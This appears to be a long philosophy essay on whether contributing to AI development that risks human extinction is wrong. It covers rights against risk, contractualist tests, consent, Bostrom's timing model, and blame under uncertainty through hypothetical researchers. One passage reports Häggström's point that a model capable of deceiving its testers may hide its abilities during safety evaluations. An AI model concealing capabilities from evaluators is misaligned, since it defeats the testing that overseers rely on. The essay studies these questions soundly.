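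A defender could answer that we avoid risks only because we want to avoid harms, so running a risk is like setting off late for an appointment. If the train happens to be fast, you arrive on time and have broken no promise. But this doesn't help Ben decide whether to take the job. He can't just follow the instruction "do not end humanity", because he doesn't know whether his work will end it. He has to decide how large a chance is too large, and any rule for deciding that would be about risk.

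### A right not to be put at risk

In the 1980s the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked whether people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed. David McCarthy later argued that they do. If so, Ben infringed this right as soon as his work added to the danger, and he wronged the eight billion people he endangered whatever the outcome.

According to Rowe, McCarthy also argued that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even if they do no harm. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend this theory against objections that Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein made to closely related ideas.

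If the compensation equals the expected loss and a life is valued at $10 million, a round figure, then a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $10 per person. That is $80 billion for everyone on Earth, which a very large company might just be able to pay. A 10% risk would cost $1 million per person, or $8 quadrillion in total, dozens of times what the world produces in a year. On these terms, nobody could afford the risk that Ana and Ben's industry is taking.

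### Whether the risk is itself a harm

Some philosophers respond directly to the person-affecting principle by arguing that being put at risk makes people worse off. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that we have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that anyone who inflicts one damages that interest. Other things being equal, we would all prefer not to face a chance of harm, and she thinks that thwarting this preference harms us. Adriana Placani argues that risking harm to people without their consent is an affront to their moral worth, and that they have an interest in having others respect that worth.

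John Oberdiek argues that people need enough safe options to choose from to lead lives of their own. If Beth lays a trap on a path, Adam can no longer walk there safely, even if he stays at home that day. Oberdiek counts this loss of freedom as a harm, though not a material one. His account fits Ben's case well, because Adam can use another path, but nobody can avoid the risk of being replaced by AI by moving elsewhere.

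Rowe rejects all three accounts. He focuses on "pure" risks, where the harm never happens and the person at risk never learns of the danger, and argues that such a risk cannot affect that person's interests.

Rowe argues against Oberdiek with an example of Russian roulette. Adam is sitting on a park bench when Beth, unseen, aims a six-shooter at him and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that it holds one bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, so he must say that Adam faced a one-in-six risk. Rowe replies that this risk existed only in Beth's mind, and that her belief cannot make the bench unsafe in the way that a trap makes a path unsafe.

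Finkelstein avoids this objection because she means real chances, the kind that show up as frequencies in the world. Rowe therefore imagines that Beth has a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to a gun that fires at Adam if number 13 comes out. If the risk harms Adam, it must do so while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk while the machine is off and the matter is settled once a ball comes out. Rowe then imagines a perfect predictor who knows that number 13 will not come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who heard the prediction wouldn't pay anything to remove the risk, and Rowe thinks the guardian would have reason to pay if the risk were a harm in itself.

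Finkelstein could reply that a stolen lottery ticket is a loss to its owner even if a predictor knows it won't win. But the loss is the money the owner could have sold the ticket for, and Adam has nothing like that to lose.

Rowe agrees with Placani that Beth affronts Adam's dignity, since she acts as if his life were hers to gamble with. But she does this just as much when the gun holds a blank and there is no real chance that he will die. Her act therefore wrongs him whether or not the risk is a harm.

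This seems to be the best answer to the person-affecting argument. A burglar who enters an empty house, looks around and leaves everything as he found it has wronged the owner without making her any worse off. Ben can likewise have wronged people whose lives went exactly as they would have without him. Rowe does think that imposing a risk is less wrong because it is not a harm, which fits the view that Ben is less to blame than Ana.

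Many people know about the risk from AI, so it is not a pure risk. Rowe accepts that fear and anxiety are harms, but distinguishes them from the risk that causes them. If people in Ben's world lay awake worrying about AI, he helped to cause them ordinary harm. But it would be odd if this were the main complaint against him, because that would imply he could have behaved better by keeping the danger secret.

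### Why driving is allowed

According to the paralysis objection, a right against all risk of death would forbid everyday acts such as driving, or talking to anyone while we might be carrying flu. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this objection to defend building human-level AI. He says we might run somebody over on the way to work, or catch a disease while playing outside that goes on to cause human extinction. So the fact that an act risks other people's deaths cannot settle whether it is wrong. He adds that anyone who starts to argue about the numbers has "acceded to consequentialism", the theory that only consequences matter.

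Häggström accepts the point about everyday risks. He notes that a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War, so even crossing a street carries some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe. But Decker's second step doesn't follow. Someone who thinks that imposing a risk is wrong in itself can still think it worse to impose a large risk than a small one, just as someone who thinks that stealing is wrong in itself can think it worse to steal a pension than a pencil.

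The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving comes close to meeting this condition, because drivers endanger one another to a roughly similar degree and even people who don't drive depend on ambulances and deliveries.

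AI development fits Hansson's condition poorly. A few thousand people endanger eight billion others, who impose no comparable risk on them. The developers also receive salaries and shares, while a farmer who has never used their products bears the same risk of extinction. The condition could still be met if the farmer stood to gain enough from the technology, so a defender of Ben has to say what the farmer can expect to gain.

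Burri answers the objection in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm* (2020) by pointing out that we may drive only if we take precautions, such as learning how to drive and adjusting our speed to the weather. She compares a careful driver whose car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian with a man in Thomson's example who flips his hallway light switch and, through a freak series of coincidences, sends a deadly flash of lightning into his neighbour's house. For Burri, driving is a foreseeably risky activity and switching on a light is not, because only the driver had to observe duties of care.

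Permission to drive therefore comes with conditions, and it doesn't extend to every activity that risks death. A developer who appeals to it needs to take precautions that reduce the danger to roughly that of careful driving. Ana and Ben took all their precautions and still estimated the risk at 10%.

### A risk that falls on everyone at once

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. They compare people's complaints one at a time, and many refuse to add small complaints together, so no number of headaches could outweigh a death. To apply this to risk, they must decide how strong a complaint someone has about a harm that may never happen.

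Johann Frick defends an ex ante test, although he doesn't think it covers all of morality. On this test, we discount each person's complaint by how unlikely they are to suffer the harm. Almost everyone gains more from living in a society with cars than they lose from a tiny chance of being killed by one, so nobody can reasonably reject a principle that permits careful driving.

On an ex post test, we consider people as they will be once the outcome is known. Driving in a large country is practically certain to kill somebody, and that person can complain of having died for other people's convenience, however unlikely they were beforehand to be the victim. The paralysis objection, that such a test would forbid ordinary activities, then applies fully again. Emma Curran, who has applied both tests to catastrophic risks, discounts ex post complaints by the chance that the outcome causing them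 will occur. Otherwise a one-in-a-billion chance of somebody's death would count as heavily as a certain death.

Two risks with the same expected number of deaths show how the tests differ:

| Risk to eight billion people | Each person's chance of dying | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, unconnected risks | 1 in a million | almost certain | 8,000 |
| One risk that kills everyone or no one | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |

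On the ex ante test, complaints about the separate risks and the shared risk are equally strong, because each person faces the same chance of death. On the discounted ex post test, the separate risks are much worse. Almost certainly, some people will die from them, so their complaints are hardly discounted, whereas a complaint about the shared risk is discounted to a millionth of its full strength. This result is uncomfortable because only the shared risk could end humanity.

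The ex ante and discounted ex post tests agree when everyone lives or dies together, because the chance that any particular person dies is then the same as the chance that anyone does. If the 10% risk is a risk of extinction, each person can complain on both tests of a one-in-ten chance of early death, which is a far more serious complaint than a pedestrian has against a careful driver.

But contractualists who never add complaints together must also say that imposing this risk on eight billion people is no worse than imposing it on one, which is very hard to believe. They could avoid this problem by adding complaints together when each is as serious as a one-in-ten chance of death. Contractualists also have trouble explaining why losing all future generations would be bad, because people who never exist have no complaints. Curran argues that, on either test, future people have only extremely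 weak claims on us to prevent catastrophes.

### How much risk, and who has to prove it

Häggström's argument against the AI companies doesn't depend on any of these theories. Writing in August 2025, he compares the taxi driver who offers to jump the opening bridge with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether to release the GPT-5 model. He thinks three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. We know the odds of the jump but have no reliable odds for the model. The stakes are vastly greater with AI, for good as well as ill. And the driver at least asks his passengers first, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people he might endanger.

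The point about the stakes is open to dispute because a greater prize might justify a greater risk. The point about the odds is too, because an unknown risk might turn out to be small. Häggström responds to the second objection that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. He puts the risk well into double-digit percentages, but someone who thinks it is much lower could still accept that developers must show that it is small.

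He also argues that they currently cannot prove it. AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, but no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A model capable of deceiving its testers may hide what it can do. Testers also have to run a model before they know whether it is safe to run, and doing so is dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people. Häggström concludes that it is morally impermissible for the companies to keep building ever more powerful AI.

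A critic could object that hardly any new technology would pass this standard of proof. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb had not entirely ruled out that it would ignite the atmosphere. The standard would certainly be excessive for a household appliance such as a toaster, but it is easier to defend when a single mistake could kill everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from it.

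Someone still has to say how small a risk must be to be acceptable. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström presents the figure somewhat differently, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson sees no good enough reason to halt AI, partly because AI might save us from other dangers.

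Some readers mistook the 2%, the most danger Aaronson might accept, for an estimate of how dangerous AI is. He corrected them in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but then separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. Faust, in the legend, bargained only with his own soul, whereas a 2% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 160 million expected deaths.

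A 2% limit on risk also means little until we know how many times developers may take that risk. If each release carries a 2% risk, humanity has about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, developers would have to limit the risk of each release to about 0.06%.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* extends this reasoning, arguing that if people are willing to risk extinction whenever the benefits look good enough, they will do so repeatedly until humanity dies out. The essay therefore argues for refusing now, unless AI would reduce other extinction risks by at least as much as it adds, or the alternative is worse than extinction. A commenter replies that success could bring a stable world in which nobody needs to gamble again. If so, the 49% doesn't apply to the final step, but it still matters for the earlier releases, each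 of which may add risk without bringing that stability.

### The case for accepting the risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a major medical advance everyone now alive will be dead within several decades. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure ageing and disease.

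His simplest model supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, it reduces everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, it kills everyone at once. Launching it with a probability *x* of failure raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. At Ana and Ben's 10%, the average person could expect another 1,260 years. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

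Developers could also wait while safety research brings the risk down. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year reduces the risk by more than roughly the share of people who would die in that year. If research cuts the risk by a fifth every year, then under his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 10%. Ana and Ben estimate the risk at about 10%, so on this model they might be launching at the right time.

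However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. With that death rate, the same formula implies that waiting is better until the risk falls to about 3%. His more elaborate models allow for safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study. In many of these, the best policy is to move quickly to that point and then pause for some months or a few years.

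Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. It counts only people alive now, and in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct standpoint. Including future generations could reverse the result. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of ten billion lives. Häggström prefers not to rely on this figure, because he thinks the danger to people already alive is reason enough to stop.

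Decker goes further than Bostrom, arguing that extinction is merely "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen" and that death does not harm the dead because they experience nothing. But every murder also just brings forward a death that was going to happen anyway. Decker would presumably say that murder is wrong because it breaks rules people would agree on, since he bases the rest of his ethics on what they could negotiate. In that case, his defence of AI depends on his prediction that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

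Many people might well gain on average from an early launch. On the ex ante test, this is Ben's best defence, because those who bear the risk also stand to benefit. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people, who can more easily wait.

A healthy ten-year-old might have 75 good years ahead of her. She would also gain on average if Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is right, but she may care about more than the average. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. She would be hard to call unreasonable if she preferred an ordinary life to gambling it on a very long one.

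Average life expectancy also leaves out how the deaths are distributed. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 800 million people, chosen at random, and to give everyone else 1,400 years. The average person could expect 1,260 years, just as with Ben's gamble, but hardly anyone would compare this to surgery. A defender of the gamble can correctly reply that it doesn't sacrifice some people to benefit others, since everyone shares the same fate, but this also means that nobody survives if it fails.

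### Asking the people at risk

Surgeons also ask for their patients' consent before they operate, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". A surgeon may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without asking, but most of the world's adults could give an opinion.

It is less clear what asking people to consent to the risk from AI would involve. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't have it. If everyone on Earth had the same power over AI, any one person could stop it, and Häggström accepts that such a rule would have halted technological progress. Without that power, some people face a risk they never agreed to. Hansson thinks that we should not then speak of informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

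In a 2025 paper, Häggström calls for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for agreement from at least a solid majority of the world's population. One reader told him that they would accept a 1% risk in exchange for the benefits and would seriously consider 20%. Häggström doubted that most people would agree, and answered that in any case they should be asked first.

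Aaronson objects that if we ask who gave OpenAI the right to release language models, we could just as well ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press or electric power. Nobody did, and few people now wish they had waited for permission. But no printer thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the press would kill everyone. The case for asking people first grows stronger as the risk to them increases, and stronger still when they cannot avoid it.

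Majority consent would not remove every complaint. If 60% of eight billion people agreed, 3.2 billion would not have agreed, and many of those would be children too young to be asked. But majority consent would change what Ben is doing, because he would be carrying out a decision that most of the people at risk had made, whereas now he has at most his employer's permission.

### What one contributor answers for

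Ben creates only a little of the 10% risk. Suppose that 10,000 people contribute equally to it. Each then adds one chance in 100,000 that AI kills everyone, or 80,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that there was a 99% chance that someone else would have done the same work if Ben had turned the job down. His decision to accept it then adds only one chance in ten million, or 800 expected deaths.

| Added chance of extinction | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
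|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in ten million | 800 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |

Häggström thinks such calculations should be taken very seriously even when the probabilities are very small, so on his view Ben would need a good reason to do something with an expected loss of 800 lives.

Ben, though, adds only a tiny risk for any one person. If contractualists looked only at his contribution, they might find that nobody had a serious complaint against him. They would then have to clear each of his 9,999 colleagues for the same reason, although the whole group runs a 10% risk of killing everyone. Contractualists can avoid this because they assess principles that apply to everybody. A principle that allowed Ben to take part would also allow his colleagues to take part, so the complaint against it is about the whole 10%.

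Ben could also use small numbers in his own defence. About 170,000 people die every day, or 118 a minute. If his work brought a successful superintelligence forward by 68 minutes, and it immediately stopped all those deaths, he would save about 8,000 people. That would balance a one-in-a-million increase in the risk. The defence relies on very optimistic assumptions about how quickly AI could stop people from dying, and it doesn't address the objection that Ben had no right to gamble with other people's lives. It also works only if tiny contributions count, so Ben cannot use it and then dismiss his share of the danger as too small to matter.

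## Philosophical arguments on whose probability counts

Every calculation about Ben's share of the danger uses his own estimate of 10%. A colleague who read the same papers might put the risk at 0.1%, and in Ben's world AI never in fact replaced anybody. Whether he took an unjustified risk depends partly on whether we judge him by his own estimate, his colleague's, or the facts.

### A doctor and three drugs

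The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case in which the possible answers lead to different verdicts. A doctor can choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot find out which.

She should surely prescribe drug A. Yet she knows that A is not the best drug for him, because one of the other two would cure him. Suppose it is B. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defines objectivism as the view that the right act is whichever would in fact have the best consequences. On this view, the doctor acts wrongly unless she prescribes B. Some objectivists accept this. According to Mason, Fred Feldman insists, about a similar case, that the right act is the one that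 would actually be best, although the doctor could find the right drug only by gambling with the patient's life.

Derek Parfit thought that people may disagree needlessly about such cases because they use "wrong" in different senses. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes his definitions, which come to this:

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts.
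- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and whose beliefs were true.
- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the person's own beliefs about the facts were true.

In the magazine's example, someone takes a baby's candy and throws it in the dirt for fun, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. This was not wrong relative to the facts, since it saved the baby's life, but it was wrong relative to the thief's beliefs. A kinder person might let the baby enjoy candy labeled as poisonous to infants because they didn't grasp what the label meant. That would be wrong relative to both the facts and the evidence, but not relative to the kinder person's beliefs.

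Ben is a little like the thief. His work may in fact have done no harm, but given what he believed, it carried a one-in-ten risk to everybody's future.

Parfit wanted to keep all of these senses. The doctor has to write one prescription, however, and it doesn't help her to hear that drug A is wrong in one sense and right in another. Michael Zimmerman, who held that Emil is as blameworthy as Ben, therefore looks for a single answer. On his Prospective View, a person ought to do whatever has the greatest expectable value, given the evidence available to them. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, sets out his figures. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, no treatment 0 and death −100. If B and C are each as likely to cure as to kill, the value of prescribing either is

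0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25

whereas a drug that is certain to give a partial cure is worth 40.

Zimmerman supports this view with an argument about conscientiousness. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Yet a conscientious doctor would deliberately prescribe the safe drug, knowing that another would be better. So it cannot be wrong in itself to prescribe something other than the best drug.

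Smith replies with a case in which the doctor, Harry, cannot estimate the probabilities. Harry is treating a patient for a tremor. If he does nothing, at worst she will lose the use of a foot. One treatment could leave her without the use of her left hand, and another without the use of her right hand, which would be worse still. A reliable senior colleague tells Harry that doing nothing does not have the greatest expectable value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor might still do nothing, to rule out the worst outcomes. The doctor would then be deliberately doing what is wrong according to the Prospective View, so Zimmerman's argument would count against his own view too. Smith concludes that the argument is faulty, but does not claim that people should always guard against the worst case. Zimmerman later revised his view significantly in response, according to *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*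 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

People who build AI are closer to Harry than to the doctor with three drugs, because they have no reliable odds. If they followed a rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome, they would stop, since nothing is worse than extinction. But they couldn't use the rule to choose if stopping could also end in extinction, for instance because humanity would then face some other danger without AI's help. They would have to estimate probabilities, however roughly. Zimmerman (2006) concedes in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* that there may be no very helpful answer for someone who doesn't know what they ought to do.

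Those who reject objectivism disagree about whether to judge an act by the person's evidence or by their beliefs. Kiesewetter, in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, counts Zimmerman and T. M. Scanlon as favoring evidence and Jackson as favoring belief. Mason sides with evidence, because actual beliefs can be crazy. A researcher might be certain that AI is harmless because a fortune-teller said so, and it would be odd if that made the work permissible. Mason proposes judging acts by what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances. This agent is good enough at estimating probabilities and seeing what is at stake, but not perfectly rational.

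According to *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zimmerman argues that if our obligations depend partly on our evidence, so do the rights that others hold against us. If he is right, whether Ben violated anyone's right not to be put at risk depends partly on the evidence Ben had.

### Whether blame rises with the risk

It seems obvious that, other things being equal, a person who culpably takes a bigger risk with someone else's life deserves more blame. Placani and Broadhead (2021), in *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, call this the "blameworthiness tracks risk" thesis. In one of their examples, Rob fires a ten-chamber pistol at Anne. If her death counts as −100, the expected harm is −10 with one bullet and −50 with five. Neither shot is justifiable, but the shot with five bullets is harder to justify, so Rob seems more to blame for it.

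They argue that the thesis runs into two problems, and both matter for AI.

One argument concerns the reference class problem. Statisticians estimate how likely an event is by counting how often similar events have happened, but the estimate depends on which events they count as similar. Placani and Broadhead imagine that John holds a knife to Mary's throat. Mary is a 34-year-old woman, a haemophiliac and a jujitsu expert. John is very likely to harm her if we class her as a haemophiliac, less likely if we class her as a 34-year-old woman, and least likely if we class her as a jujitsu expert. If blame depends on risk, we can't say how much blame John deserves until we know which description to use, and it would be absurd to blame him a different amount under each description.

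The problem is acute for an event with no precedent. Someone who classes advanced AI with other new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, may infer that the risk is close to zero. Another person may class it with the arrival of a more capable rival and infer that the risk is high, since every other human species that once shared the planet with ours has died out. A common recommendation is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the narrowest class here, the creation of machines more capable than people at everything, has no past cases.

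Placani and Broadhead try to solve this problem by treating a probability as a particular person's degree of belief. John can't control which reference classes Mary belongs to, but he does control his decision to threaten her, which he makes in light of the danger he thinks he is creating. So they suggest that his blame should depend on how much risk he believes he is imposing. They acknowledge that this solution is incomplete, because people often base their beliefs on frequencies and then have to choose a reference class themselves. But it does give us a figure to work with, since we can ask Ben how likely he thinks AI is to replace humanity, while nobody knows the true chance.

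The other problem concerns people who want the harm. Devin plans to blind his husband, Angel, by putting a chemical in his contact lens solution. In one version, the only chemical he can find has a 10% chance of working. In another, he finds one with a 60% chance, with no more effort. Placani and Broadhead argue that he is equally blameworthy in both because he made the same decision for the same reason and couldn't control what the sellers had in stock. In the first version, he would have used the stronger chemical if he could have bought it.

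Iris resembles Devin. She wants AI to replace humanity and joins an AI company to help make that happen. She thinks its project has a 10% chance of succeeding, which may disappoint her, and she would gladly have joined one with a 60% chance if she had been offered a job there. By Placani and Broadhead's reasoning, she is as blameworthy at 10% as she would have been at 60%, so her low estimate is no defence.

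For Ben, the difference between 10% and 60% matters more. He regards the danger as a drawback, so we learn something about him from how much of it he will accept. If he would have resigned at 20%, he cares more about other people's lives than someone who would have stayed at 60%.

The argument about Devin depends on his being unable to choose the chemical. If Iris had chosen the 10% project over the 60% one, we might doubt that she wanted replacement very much. The argument also depends on the claim that luck in circumstances doesn't affect blame. Placani and Broadhead accept that someone who believes in moral luck could call Devin worse when he uses the stronger chemical. Even so, it would be strange to consider Iris only one-sixth as blameworthy because her employer's project was less likely to succeed.

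Iris might say she means no harm because she believes the successors will be better than we are. Parfit describes another sense of "wrong" that would suit her, in which an act is wrong only if the person doing it believes it is wrong. Mason gives the example of an officer who orders a court martial because years in the army have brainwashed him into sincerely thinking it his duty. We can call him a man of conscience without agreeing that he ought to have done it. Likewise, Iris's clear conscience does not justify her actions to the people she hopes to replace.

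### Three colleagues with the same job

Ben, Farid and Greta are colleagues who do the same job, and each adds the same amount to the risk that AI replaces humanity. Ben thinks the chance of this is 10%. Farid thinks it is 0.1%, after months of reading the arguments on both sides and talking to people who disagreed with him. Greta has heard that some people worry about AI, but she has never looked into it and would have to make up a figure if asked.

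The fact-relative standard cannot distinguish between the three, because the facts are the same for all of them. They all acted wrongly if their work helps AI to replace humanity, but if AI never does, none of them acted wrongly, at least as far as this danger is concerned. None of them could have used this standard when deciding whether to take the job.

The evidence-relative standard also treats them alike if the same evidence is available to all of them. Suppose a reasonable person who studied it would put the risk at 5%. Then Ben has overestimated the risk and Farid has underestimated it, but all three took part in something with a 5% chance of ending in replacement, so if that was wrong for one of them, it was wrong for all of them. However, evidence that is generally available may not be available to a particular person. Greta could have read everything Farid read, but she didn't, and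 Smith notes that Zimmerman's view uses only information immediately available to the person who has to act. If the reports in the company library don't count until Greta opens them, she may have had too little evidence for the work to be wrong for her.

They differ sharply under the belief-relative standard. Ben thinks he is running a risk a hundred times as large as the one Farid thinks he is running. Greta doesn't think she is running any risk.

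| Standard | Ben | Farid | Greta |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts, if AI never replaces humanity | no wrong | no wrong | no wrong |
| The facts, if it does | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Shared evidence that supports 5% | ran a 5% risk | ran a 5% risk | ran a 5% risk |
| What each believed | accepted a 10% risk | accepted a 0.1% risk | accepted no risk she knew of |

Farid looks cautious only when his estimate is compared with Ben's. If replacement means extinction, Farid's estimate of a 0.1% chance amounts to eight million expected deaths, so he, like Ben, needs a very good reason for doing the work.

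### Why the candid researcher looks worst

If we judge people only by their own beliefs, Ben, who faced the danger, is the most to blame, and Greta, who never thought about it, is the least. Özbe's scale has the same awkward consequence. A researcher could avoid blame by not thinking about the risk, and a company could keep its staff blameless by discouraging them from discussing it.

The complaint against Ben is that he took the job despite his estimate, not that he made the estimate. If he had arrived at the same 10% and turned the job down, he would have acted better than either of his colleagues. Thinking about the danger gave him a chance to act well, which Greta never had. He may have used his knowledge in ways that count in his favour, for example by warning other people, but he can't claim credit for his honesty as though it made the work itself less dangerous.

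Greta can't excuse herself simply by having no opinion. A demolition contractor has to check that a building is empty before blowing it up, and having no view on whether anyone was inside would be no defence. Placani and Broadhead allow that a person can be to blame for a mistaken belief if they ought to have known better, if they should have taken steps to find out, or if the correct information was widely available. The same criticism applies to having no belief at all. How thoroughly someone ought to inquire presumably depends on what is at stake and how much effort it would take. Farid spent months on the subject, but Greta would have needed only an afternoon to discover that well-informed people in her own office were worried.

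This makes Greta's ignorance look culpable, but philosophers disagree about what culpable ignorance requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually accept that a person can be blamed for an act only if they had enough control over it and suitable knowledge or beliefs. So even if Greta's work was wrong by the evidence-relative standard, her ignorance may still excuse her.

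Zimmerman's "origination thesis" is that all blame goes back to some wrong the person committed knowingly, as Robichaud (2025) explains in a review of Zimmerman's book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*. Suppose Greta once received an invitation to a talk on AI risk, thought "I really ought to go to that", and went to lunch instead. Her ignorance might then go back to a knowing wrong, and she could be to blame for what she did as a result. But if it never crossed her mind that she ought to find out more, Zimmerman would excuse her. He himself calls his view "pretty radical". It would excuse a great many people, since those who think least about a danger are also the least likely to notice that they should think about it more.

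Greta is easier to blame on other accounts. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, contrasts the view that ignorance is culpable only if people knew they had to inform themselves with attributionism, on which ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern. An attributionist would blame Greta if she never looked into the danger because she didn't care about other people's safety, but would blame her less if she had been exhausted by a new baby. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, objects that accounts like Zimmerman's rely on too narrow an idea of control, and argues that a person's capacities matter instead. Greta is an intelligent adult who works on AI every day, so she was capable of noticing that it might be dangerous.

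Albuquerque (2024), in *Recklessness and Responsibility*, takes a position between these. It argues that a person is to blame for an outcome only if, when they acted, they had some awareness that their action was risky in a general way and were disposed to believe in the specific risk. The awareness needn't be an explicit thought. Greta might meet this condition if she has a background sense that powerful AI is dangerous and would quickly work out how it could threaten everyone if she considered it. She would not meet it if she knew that skipping the talk would leave her ignorant but had no idea that her ignorance could endanger anybody. Albuquerque would then criticise how she forms her beliefs but would not blame her for the harm.

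Albuquerque's account also bears on Ben and Farid, because it measures the risk by what a reasonable person with the agent's evidence would conclude, not by the agent's own estimate. Once Farid is aware of the danger, his estimate of 0.1% doesn't limit how much he can be to blame. Ben's belief that the risk was worth taking doesn't excuse him either, since Albuquerque holds that a person may be to blame for an unjustified risk they thought was justified.

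Farid did look, and his difficulty is that other people who looked just as hard disagree with him. Suppose he considers Ben as well informed and as sensible as himself. If he simply averages their figures, he gets about 5%, which is fifty times his own estimate. Averaging the figures as proportions, by taking the square root of their product, gives 1%. Even if he gives his own figure nine times as much weight as Ben's, the ordinary average is still about 1.1%:

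0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

Ben should move towards Farid for the same reason, but the change affects what he ought to do less. If Ben drops from 10% to 5%, the risk is still enormous, whereas if Farid rises from 0.1% to 1%, the number of expected deaths increases tenfold. Farid also has to allow for the chance that his reasoning is mistaken, and for the fact that he is paid to do work that his conclusion permits. He could keep his low figure if he had found a flaw in the other side's arguments that they couldn't answer. If he only has a different hunch, a reasonable person in his position would be less confident.

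It seems best to use the evidence to decide whether the work was wrong, and how each person formed their beliefs to decide how much blame they deserve. Farid would then be the least to blame, provided he gave the disagreement due weight. Greta is negligent if she should have looked into the subject, and people usually regard negligence as a lesser fault than recklessness, so she may still be less to blame than Ben. But her ignorance excuses her much less than it would if only beliefs counted, and it doesn't excuse her at all if she avoided the subject for fear of what she would find.

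### What survival shows about the risk

If AI never replaces humanity, that will do little to show that Farid was right and there was nothing to worry about, because Ben also thought that humanity would probably survive.

Suppose one camp of experts put the risk at 1% and another put it at 20%. The optimists gave survival a probability of 0.99, and the pessimists gave it 0.80. Someone who thought beforehand that the two camps were equally likely to be right should, after humanity survives, give the optimists a probability of

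0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55%

So the good outcome hardly vindicates them. It is even weaker evidence for Farid's estimate over Ben's, which put the probability of survival at 0.999 and 0.90 respectively. Survival would raise the probability that Farid was right from 50% to about 53%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, as in the earlier case of the careful and careless companies, and would raise the probability that the pessimists were right from 50% to about 95%.

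Surviving many times would be stronger evidence. If both camps meant their figures to apply separately to each of ten new models, and humanity survived all ten, the probability that the optimists were right would rise to about 89%. This holds only if the pessimists expected a 20% risk from every model. If they were worried about some later, more capable system, both camps expected people to survive the earlier ones, so their survival favours neither. People may still treat it as proof that the danger was never real because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been more likely after learning that it happened.

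Whether humanity's survival matters to blame depends on the standard. By the fact-relative standard, survival means that nobody caused a catastrophe, so no probability is left to estimate. By the evidence-relative standard, Ben and Farid's blame depends on what they had reason to believe when they did the work, before they knew how it would turn out. If Jackson's doctor picks drug B on a hunch and cures her patient, she still took an even chance of killing him. Survival could help Farid only indirectly, by making it slightly more likely that he had read the evidence well.

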